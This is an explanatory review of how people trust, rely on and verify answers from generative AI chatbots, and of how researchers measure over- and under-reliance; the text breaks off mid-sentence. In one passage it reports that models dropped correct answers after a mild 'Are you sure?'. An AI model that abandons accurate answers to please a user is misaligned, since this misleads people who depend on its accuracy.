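# How context, oversight and verifiability shape user trust in generative AI

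## What do trust, reliance and verification mean here?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code or images on request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. People ask chatbots for facts, advice and drafts, and often act on the reply without being able to see what it is based on. Psychologists and computer scientists study when people do this, whether they do it more often when the answer is right, and what influences them. Much of these researchers' vocabulary comes from older work on autopilots, alarms and factory controls.

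Suppose someone applying for a master's degree asks a chatbot when applications close. The chatbot gives a fluent, definite answer of 15 March, "according to the official notice", but no link. The applicant cannot tell from this whether the notice exists, is from this year or is for a different programme. She has to decide whether to plan around 15 March, look for the notice or call the admissions office. If the deadline is actually 1 March and she relies on the reply, she will miss it and have to wait a year. If the notice does not exist, the reply is a hallucination, meaning plausible generated content that is false or that the relevant source does not support.

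Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) mention a real dispute of this kind in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle wrong answers from chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

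### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definitions. Trust is an attitude, a person's sense that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is a behaviour, and a user relies on a chatbot when its output affects what they decide or do.

Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but it doesn't determine it. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still run the machine by hand, because switching the controller on takes too long or requires more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. An applicant with no faith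 in chatbots may still go by the date one gives her if the admissions office is shut and she has to book a flight tonight. Researchers therefore can't use a questionnaire about trust in place of a record of what people did.

Reliance can go wrong in two ways, and Lee and See give examples of both from before chatbots. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In some paper mills, on the other hand, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse. Work on generative AI mostly speaks of over-reliance and under-reliance, and Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, set the terms out in a grid much like this one:

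| | The user follows the answer | The user rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Passi and colleagues point out that the grid assumes somebody knows the truth and that an answer is wholly right or wholly wrong, whereas a chatbot may give the right deadline and the wrong list of documents. The grid also grades by outcome. They quote an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person who gets a task right 60% of the time has help from an AI that gets it right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI when unsure is sensible, but whenever the AI is wrong, doing so is classed as over-reliance. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead, by whether the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better. Most experiments still grade by outcome, since the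 researchers know which answers are wrong, often because they put the mistakes there themselves (known as planted errors). Below, the grid's terms also refer to outcomes.

Grading reliance by its outcome also fails to distinguish a user who accepts a correct answer after reading the evidence from one who accepts it because the interface looks authoritative. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) therefore separates reliance that happens to match the truth from reliance for which the user has adequate grounds.

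Calibration is the match between how reliable a user thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is. Lee and See call the mismatches overtrust and distrust. A user can be well calibrated on average and still over-rely on a system. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, a user who believes this is perfectly calibrated, but if she follows every answer, she over-relies one time in ten. To do better, she needs to vary her trust from case to case. Lee and See call part of this functional specificity, which means trusting particular functions of a system instead of the whole. An applicant with high functional specificity might let a chatbot polish her cover letter but refuse to rely on it for dates.

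Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies and sorted the sources of trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the type of task and the system itself. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or with others like it. People with a trusting disposition can still monitor automation carefully. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

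### From scepticism to verification to reliance

A user who avoids a wrong answer may have doubted it, checked it, or simply ignored it. Blanchard and colleagues argue that studies of chatbots often run these together, and they separate three steps. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, and here they distinguish attempted from successful verification, because people can check and still miss the error. Reliance, as before, is whether the answer affects the decision. The steps form a natural chain (doubt prompts a check, and the check changes what the user does), but the chain can break at any link. Suppose again that the chatbot has given 15 March:

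- The applicant puts the date in her calendar and thinks no more about it. She relies on the answer with neither scepticism nor verification.
- She suspects that the date is last year's, but it is Sunday night and she plans around it anyway. She is sceptical, does not check, and relies.
- She searches for the date and lands on an old forum post that repeats it. She has attempted verification, and the error survives.
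- She has no doubts at all, but she always looks up dates before filling in a form, so she opens the admissions page. She verifies without scepticism.
- She never believes chatbots about dates and throws the answer away unchecked. If it was right, this is under-reliance.
- She finds 1 March on the admissions page, decides that the page must be out of date, and goes with the chatbot. Her check turned up the truth and changed nothing.

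The last case is an instance of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system even when contrary evidence is available.

The distinctions matter because people need different help in each case. A prompt to look twice might help someone who never doubted the date, but someone who doubted it on a Sunday night needed a source she could open. Researchers have seldom looked at the early steps directly. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies and mark all of them as examining reliance, six as examining verification and only two as examining scepticism. So when an intervention reduces reliance on wrong answers, readers often can't tell whether it made people more doubtful, made them better at checking, or just put them off the tool.

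Blanchard and colleagues also describe two ways users become sceptical of an answer. Something in it may look wrong, such as a contradiction with an earlier sentence or with something the user already knows. Users may also doubt an answer because of the kind of content it contains, such as numbers, citations, medical guidance or policy provisions. Nothing in the answer the applicant received looks wrong to her, so she will doubt it only if she already knows that chatbots tend to get deadlines wrong.

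### Why generative AI differs from older decision aids

A collision alarm sounds or stays silent, and a credit-scoring model returns a number. Because these outputs are bounded, an engineer can count false alarms and print the rate in a manual. Generative AI produces open-ended claims, summaries and explanations. Karnatak and colleagues say these resemble testimony, since they reach the user as fluent statements of the kind a knowledgeable person might make. A single reply may contain a dozen claims, each right or wrong in its own way, and the wording or the answer may change when the user repeats the question.

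Right and wrong answers also look alike because a language model produces both by the same process and in the same tone, as Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) explain in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The model computes which words are likely to come next, with a little random variation, rather than retrieving sentences from a document. After "The sun rises in the", it will usually continue with "east" but occasionally with something else. Training keeps no record of the sources behind an answer, so users have to verify it themselves. A chatbot that searches the web can supply links, but someone still has to open them. According to Passi and colleagues, users tend to treat an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, though a hallucination can have all three.

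OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) proves that the statistical goal of a model's initial training leads to errors even if the training text contains none. The proof compares generating text with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. A model that generates only valid statements has in effect sorted every statement it could have produced, so generating is at least as hard as sorting. Where sorting is error-prone, the generated text will therefore contain errors too. There are exceptions, such as a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, but they would not be useful in practice.

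Users also can't count on asking the chatbot to check itself, because a second reply from the same system is weak evidence about whether the first was correct. Passi and colleagues cite research in which models of the time often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after a challenge as mild as "Are you sure?"

Generative AI is also uneven. Researchers speak of a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model may do very well at one task and fail at a similar one that looks no harder. This makes Lee and See's functional specificity difficult to achieve. The operator of a paper mill could learn over months which controller to watch, but a chatbot user can move from a cover letter to visa rules to a deadline within one conversation. Nothing in the prose shows her when she has moved from a task the model does well to one it does badly.

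### How often current models guess

These difficulties would matter less if chatbots reliably declined questions they could not answer correctly, and some now come close. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of 3,000 open-answer questions, on subjects from law and health to software engineering, which models may decline to answer. In autumn 2026, the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported a "hallucination rate" as low as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The scores on the same page imply a rate of about 57% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

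The 57% rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, and doesn't by itself show how often the model is wrong overall.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much those two things can differ. At its highest setting, it has the best accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong and about 9% were partial or declined. The 57% is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right. Only about one in eight of its definite answers was false.

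The results of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) are limited because the test uses deliberately hard questions and measures recall without search tools or supplied documents. They do not directly apply to a chatbot that opens the admissions page before answering. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy when it revised the test in October, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable. On the earlier version, it had recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, a large improvement.

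The term "hallucination rate" can also mislead. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The 2% and 51% figures for the same model must measure different things. In practice, the trust the applicant learned with one model may be misplaced with another. If she is used to a model that declines when it lacks a fact, she will take a definite date as a good sign, but it is a much weaker sign from a model that usually guesses.

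### Context, oversight and verifiability

Context includes the task someone uses an answer for, the stakes (what harm a mistake would do, and to whom), and the setting, including time pressure and who provides the chatbot. If the applicant gets the date from a chatbot on the university's own website, rather than from a general-purpose one, she may reasonably take it as coming from the university.

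Oversight here means the review of AI output by a person who can correct or stop it. That person may be the user or someone else, such as an admissions officer who approves replies before they go out. A reviewer who over-relies on the system will pass along its mistakes, so human review does not guarantee that anyone catches them. Whether a review takes place is also distinct from whether the user believes it does, since only the belief can affect her trust when she reads the answer.

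Verifiability is how easily and reliably a given user can find out whether an output is right, so the same output can be more verifiable for one user than for another. The admissions officer can confirm the deadline at a glance, but the applicant may need to make a phone call, and an applicant who can't read the language of the notice may first need a translator. Verification is the act of checking, and even a highly verifiable answer can go unchecked, as the Air Canada case shows, where the correct information was on the airline's website. A citation alone does not make an answer verifiable. Karnatak and colleagues require that users be able to determine whether the source supports the specific claim, and to challenge the answer if it does not. A link to the dated notice for the applicant's own programme would let her check the deadline in a minute, whereas a link to the university's home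 page would not help her much.

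## How are trust and reliance measured?

Researchers mostly have to ask people about their trust, but they can observe reliance. To judge whether the applicant was right to rely on the chatbot, they also need to know whether 15 March was the correct date, and it helps to know what she would have done without the chatbot. Laboratory experiments can provide both facts, but under artificial conditions. Records of real conversations don't have that problem, though they usually lack this information.

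### Questionnaires

A trust scale is a set of statements that people rate, for example from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Researchers average the ratings into a score. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe how they built such a scale for ordinary users.

The researchers began with 14 statements about qualities that people might look for in an AI system: competence, benevolence, integrity (whether it seems truthful), emotional responsiveness and transparency. They tested the statements on 127 people, interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school about when they trust AI, and revised the statements based on what they heard. In December 2025, they put the 14 statements to an online panel. They kept 934 of the 1,227 responses after removing, among others, people who failed attention checks or had never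 heard of generative AI.

Lai and colleagues then tested how many distinct attitudes the 14 statements measured. They used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Among the first 455 respondents, they found three groups instead of the five they had started from. They dropped two statements about benevolence and both statements about integrity because people answered them much as they answered the ones about competence. To check that the grouping wasn't specific to one sample, they ran a confirmatory factor analysis on the other 479 respondents. Three related kinds of trust fitted the answers much better than a single general one, scoring 0.967 against 0.767 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Cronbach's alpha, which runs up to 1 and shows how consistently people answer the statements within a group, was between 0.73 and 0.87.

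The ten remaining statements cover instrumental trust (the tools perform consistently, understand the user's needs and are powerful), relational trust (they show care and warmth and communicate appropriately) and what Lai and colleagues call transparency-grounded trust. For the last, respondents say whether they would trust the tools more if the tools could explain how they work, explain their outputs and provide sources.

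Lai and colleagues deliberately left stakes out of their trust scale. One interviewee had few worries about accuracy in AI-written fiction but was much more sceptical of AI-written news. Another used AI drafts for minor work and checked specialised answers against academic sources. The researchers concluded that stakes change how much trust a person needs before acting on it, but are not part of the trust itself. Leaving stakes out also makes it possible to test whether people who trust AI rely on it less when a decision is important, which the scale couldn't do if its score already included willingness to use AI for important decisions.

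Privacy, copyright and accountability were left out for a similar reason, since interviewees mostly directed those worries at companies and platforms. But distrust of companies and distrust of the technology can overlap. One interviewee distrusted generative AI as a whole because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. These worries also matter to the public. In the same study's analysis of the Chinese social network Weibo, 64% of posts about privacy and data security were negative.

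None of the finished scale's ten statements is about whether the answers are accurate, because the researchers had dropped the ones about truthfulness. The transparency statements are conditional, so someone who thoroughly distrusts chatbots may well agree that sources would help. The overall score is the mean of the three parts, so a person who averages 2 on instrumental trust, 2 on relational trust and 5 on transparency scores 3.0, the same as someone who answers 3 to everything. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional wording may draw on a different kind of judgement. In their analysis of all three parts together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes, which also gives some reason for concern.

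People with higher overall scores reported using AI more and rated their own AI literacy higher. The researchers did not test whether the scale predicts who checks answers or follows wrong ones, and other work suggests that such predictions would be rough. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

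Trust scores are also hard to compare between studies because the scales define trust differently. Lai and colleagues list eight other recent scales, including one that treats suspending critical judgement as part of trust and another that includes emotional bonding. Satisfaction is no better as a substitute for measuring behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred searching with a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

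### Answering before and after advice

Researchers can measure how much an AI's advice influences people by having them answer alone, then give a final answer after seeing the advice. The method comes from research on human advice, where it is known as the judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

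When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose someone estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55. The weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The formula does not include the true value, so the score is 0.75 whether the advice made the estimate better or worse. The advice cut this person's error from 20 to 5 if the true value was 60, but doubled it from 5 to 10 if the true value was 45.

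Two simple measures are common when people choose between fixed options. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It includes matches where the person would have chosen the same option alone. The switch fraction excludes these because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

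Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the switch fraction in two to fix this:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was right and the AI wrong}}$$

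Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the user relied on in those cases.

Suppose two users each disagree with an AI 60 times. For each of them, the AI is right in 40 of these cases and the user is right in the other 20.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
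| Switches when the AI is right (40 cases) | 30 | 38 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 4 |
| Switch fraction | 42/60 = 0.70 | 42/60 = 0.70 |
| Relative AI reliance | 30/40 = 0.75 | 38/40 = 0.95 |
| Relative self-reliance | 8/20 = 0.40 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Right final answers | 38 | 54 |

A and B have the same switch fraction, yet B ends up with 16 more right answers. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for often conflating how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. A and B are an extreme example of how the two can differ.

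Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw which words had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 0.30 without this explanation and 0.39 with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 0.72 without it and 0.69 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed any effect the explanations had on reliance.

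The two measures can also move in opposite directions, which a single combined score could hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people took more good advice (higher relative AI reliance) when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features mattered. But with those examples, people also gave up more of their own correct answers (lower relative self-reliance) than with no explanation.

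Both measures require an initial answer from the user, which doesn't suit much of what people do with chatbots. The applicant asks about the deadline because she has no idea when it is. If an experimenter made her guess first, her guess would be close to random, and abandoning it would reveal little about her judgement. The scores can also rest on very few cases. Each participant in the hotel experiment judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about eight of them. Since people working alone were right only about 55% of the time, each of the two ratios would typically depend on around four reviews per person.

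### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Someone may reject more wrong answers because they have become better at spotting them, or because they now reject more answers of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each answer seems more or less sound to the user. Right answers seem sounder on average, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones. The user accepts every answer that seems sounder than some personal cut-off.

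Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make:

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A user who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a sensitivity of 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. Suppose a warning leads the same user to accept 75% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. The sensitivity is 0.67 − (−0.36), which is again 1.03. The warning has moved the user's cut-off for accepting answers, so over-reliance has fallen from 60% to 36% and under-reliance has risen from 10% to 25%, but the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

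Researchers have recently begun to guard against this mistake. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against reading this as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. Explanations made people follow the AI somewhat more, and this effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, only one, an experiment on polite chatbots by Pak and colleagues, has signal-detection measures among its listed outcomes.

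### Comparing users with an ideal decision-maker

None of these measures takes account of what a mistake costs, or of how well anybody could have done with the information available. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build both into their approach. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree:

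$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{own answer})$$

Guo and colleagues compare people's reliance on AI with that of a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the same information and wants the highest expected payoff. They define over-reliance as following the AI more often than this decision-maker would, whereas the usual definition counts any acceptance of a wrong answer.

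To illustrate the calculation with users A and B, we give each right answer one point and assume for simplicity that the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right.

- The baseline is the better of two blind policies, always following the AI or never following it. Always following it earns 40 points.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score, which is 60 points. Reaching it means following the AI in 40 of the 60 cases.
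- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would earn if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as A and B did, which was 42 times. That means taking all 40 pieces of good advice and two bad ones, for 58 points.

Guo and colleagues then divide the user's shortfall into two parts, both measured against the gap between the baseline and the benchmark (here 20 points). Reliance loss is the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the cost of following it in the wrong cases:

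$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{\text{benchmark} - \text{constrained benchmark}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{baseline}}$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{\text{constrained benchmark} - \text{user's score}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{baseline}}$$

Both users have a reliance loss of (60 − 58)/20 = 0.1. A's discrimination loss is (58 − 38)/20 = 1.0, while B's is only 0.2. Almost all of A's loss comes from choosing the wrong moments to follow the AI. The usual measures would contradict each other about A. A scores 38, and always following the AI would have scored 40, which suggests that A should rely on the AI more, but A also accepted 12 of the 20 wrong answers, which suggests that A should rely on it less. Guo and colleagues noticed the same contradiction in published experiments.

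Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed it too often, but found that this barely reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from failing to distinguish when to follow the AI from when not to, so persuading people to trust it less would have helped very little. Guo and colleagues also looked at an earlier hotel-review experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan. The AI in that experiment was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved on always following it, which left people almost no opportunity to show good judgement.

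The benchmark is the method's weak point. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues in effect estimated it with hindsight, which exaggerates what a participant could have known and so inflates the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a more modest benchmark.

### Planted errors and small stakes

Researchers need wrong answers to measure over-reliance, and a good chatbot may not make enough errors, so many researchers insert their own. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues had 77 people solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips with a chatbot whose replies contained plausible misinformation the researchers had inserted. Because the researchers knew where each error was, they could see who copied it and who caught it. Others ask questions that have no answer or choose tasks beyond the system's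 abilities, so that the system produces the errors itself. Those errors are more natural but harder to control. A planted error may be easier to notice than a real hallucination, for instance if a changed figure no longer fits the next sentence.

Experiments also tend to need many AI errors. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment could classify 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half, which is no better than chance on a two-way choice. They interpreted the low relative AI reliance as substantial under-reliance. However, participants in the group without explanations got 55.5% right on their own, so it was reasonable to ignore this AI altogether. For comparison, only about one in eight of Claude Fable 5.2's definite answers was false on a test of deliberately hard questions.

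The AI's error rate can determine whether an intervention appears to help. The user in the signal-detection example accepted 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones before a warning, and 75% and 36% after it. If half of 100 answers are wrong, the user correctly accepts or rejects 65 before the warning and about 70 after it. If only ten are wrong, the figures are 85 before and about 74 after. Assuming the user behaves the same way in both settings, a warning that looks useful in a laboratory study with the higher error rate would do harm in ordinary use with the lower one.

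This comparison also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. With ten wrong answers in 100, the warning prevents 2.4 wrong acceptances but causes 13.5 extra rejections of right answers. It is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 5.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is clearly true for the applicant, who might lose a year by accepting a wrong answer but would only make an unnecessary phone call after rejecting a right one, and probably not true for someone settling a bet about a film.

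Participants in experiments rarely face anything like the applicant's stakes. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer, so a perfect score on all 16 reviews would have added €1.92 to a base payment of €5.83. That gives people little reason to check carefully. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Such experiments are still useful for comparing conditions, since all participants face the same small stakes, but their absolute rates of over-reliance are much less informative about a doctor or lawyer at work.

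### Edits, clicks and source visits

Most of the measures above assume that a user receives one piece of advice and makes one decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that chatbots do not fit this pattern. A conversation may run for many turns, and an early reply may shape what the user asks later. A user may keep some claims in a reply and discard others. When someone wants help with a poem or a relationship, there may be no correct answer to compare the reply with. Raees and Papangelis likewise found that researchers had developed existing measures mostly for accept-or-reject choices.

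For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives into the user's final version. One such measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. This captures partial reliance, but it counts every character equally. Correcting "15 March" to "1 March" in an application plan is a one-character edit, though it may be the only edit that matters. A user who rewrites every sentence but keeps the wrong date would appear far more independent than one who corrects only the date.

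They also propose judging reliance by outcomes. On this view, people over-rely when they rely on a chatbot and fail to reach their goal. That makes sense when the goal is to meet a deadline. But the outcome of career advice may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice, so someone who was just unlucky could be counted as over-relying.

For factual questions, researchers can record whether people open the cited sources and what they ask next. A click is evidence only that someone tried to verify the answer. An applicant checking a university deadline might open the university's home page, see nothing about deadlines and close it, and the record would still show a source visit. Someone who already knows the date has no need to click. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a person who relies heavily on the AI and hardly ever checks its answers may be over-relying even if the standard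 measures look fine. That person may have been lucky with the answers so far.

More detailed records of behaviour can supply some of this missing information. In Liu and colleagues' logs, people who over-relied heavily tended to skip reading the task, copy whole paragraphs and keep going back to the chatbot. Some also hesitated over the misinformation but then accepted it. That hesitation is a rare visible sign of scepticism that didn't change the outcome, and a score based on final answers would have missed it.

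### Conversation logs

Logs of real conversations avoid small payments and planted errors, since people are pursuing their own goals. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections, ShareChat and WildChat. Each exchange consisted of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. A language model sorted the next messages into four categories. In the applicant's case, they would look like this:

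- "Where does it say that?" is checking, because she asks for evidence or confirmation without offering a different answer.
- "The notice says 1 March" is challenging, because she disputes the answer or proposes a correction.
- "Which documents do I need?" is accepting, because she carries on without visibly questioning the date.
- "Thanks, now write me a poem" does not qualify, because it has nothing to do with the claim.

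To test the labels, a human coder reviewed 200 messages that the model had labelled as checking and 200 that it had labelled as challenging. The coder agreed with an estimated 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, which are measures of precision. Recall, the share of all real checks and challenges that the model found, is unknown because the coder did not look for ones the model had missed. It is also unknown how often two people would agree on the labels, because there was only one coder.

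A larger problem is that the collections don't record what users do outside the chat, such as clicking on sources or browsing independently. If the applicant opens the admissions page in another tab, confirms the date and returns to ask about documents, her message counts as accepting. If she finds the right date and never returns, the exchange is excluded, because Biswas and Lin include only answers that received a reply. But "Are you sure?" counts as checking, though she is only asking the system that may have made the mistake. The 28.7% of qualifying replies that they label as checking or challenging therefore measures how often people question a chatbot within the chat, and the true rate of verification could be higher or lower. The logs also don't show which answers were right, so researchers can't use them to count over-reliance.

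Incident reports have the opposite bias, since they start from cases that went wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and counted an entry as over-reliance only if all three agreed. Such a count can show that over-reliance causes real damage but not how common it is, because nobody reports the occasions when relying on an AI turned out well or when a mistake went unnoticed.

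### What the studies leave out

In Blanchard and colleagues' count of 18 studies, far more examined reliance than scepticism or verification. The behavioural outcomes in the table for the two studies of scepticism measure it only indirectly, through how often people disagreed with the AI, how deeply they searched and how accurate their decisions were. A person might disagree with an AI because they preferred their own answer, without having doubted the AI beforehand.

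Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring each step separately and distinguishing attempted from successful verification. For the applicant, that would mean recording how likely she thought it was that 15 March was correct, whether she looked for another source, what date she found there and what she put in her calendar. Her confidence in the date is the hardest to measure. People seldom consider whether a statement is true unless something prompts them, so asking about the date's accuracy may create the doubt the experimenter meant to measure. One way to detect this effect is to ask only a randomly chosen half of the participants and see whether the other half check less.

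Another gap is that none of the 18 studies in the table varied the kind of content to see whether users doubt some kinds more than others. A study that uses only medical questions can show how often people check medical answers, but not whether they check them more often than they would check a train time.

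## When is an answer worth checking?

The applicant could phone the admissions office to check the 15 March date, but people don't check every answer a chatbot gives. Most answers from a good model are right, checking takes time, and a check can miss a mistake. It is therefore sometimes reasonable to leave an answer unchecked, and some over-reliance may come from such decisions.

### Cost, detection and independent evidence

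An answer's verifiability depends on how much time, money or effort a check takes, how likely the check is to expose an error if the answer is wrong (its detection rate), and whether the check uses evidence independent of the AI.

A check can be easy to do and still provide poor evidence. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case that Karnatak and colleagues analyse, two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. After others questioned whether the decisions existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which replied that they did. This check took almost no effort, but its only evidence came from the system that had made the mistake. The court sanctioned both lawyers.

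The detection rate also depends on the kind of error. Karnatak and colleagues cite a test by Magesh and colleagues in which three legal research tools that link their answers to sources hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some of the sources the tools cited did not exist, while others were real but did not support the claim. A lawyer can quickly identify an invented case by searching for its title. To catch a real case that has been misapplied, the lawyer has to read the passage, work out whether it is part of the ruling or a non-binding remark, and make sure the law has not changed since.

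Five common kinds of output differ on all three quantities:

| Output | Cost of a check | What a check can miss | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that can be run | Seconds to run, longer to test well | Failures on inputs nobody tried | How the program behaves |
| Summary of a document the user holds | Minutes of reading | Omissions, unless the user reads everything | The document |
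| Citation | Seconds to find, much longer to read | A real source that does not support the claim | The source |
| Medical recommendation | A search of guidelines or an appointment | Errors that only a trained eye would notice | Guidelines, an examination, a second clinician |
| Forecast | Waiting for the event | Poor reasoning that happened to come true | None about the outcome until the event |

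Running code is a weaker check if the AI also wrote the tests, since the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding. Checking documents takes time. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people who checked AI-extracted details against a full science article took 46 seconds on average for each detail they judged correctly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies slow feedback and scarce expertise as the two things that make verification expensive, and both apply to medical recommendations.

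Length matters too, because people seldom check every claim in a long answer. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate what happens when a reader checks five randomly chosen claims in a text that contains two false ones. She misses both errors 22% of the time if the text has ten claims, and 88% of the time if it has 80. If she initially thought the text was equally likely to contain two errors or none, finding no errors in five claims raises her confidence that it has none from 50% to 82% for the short text, but only to 53% for the long one. To reach 80% confidence, she would have to check five claims in the short text or 40 in the long one. The calculation assumes that she never misjudges a claim she checks, so real readers would do worse unless they can guess where the errors are.

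### Over-reliance as a choice about effort

Most experiments found that explaining an AI's answers did not reduce people's over-reliance on it, as researchers had hoped it would. Some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) suggests instead that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, though not always consciously. If following an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, the explanation gives them no new reason to check the answer.

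They tested this with 731 people who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error. The five studies shared some participants:

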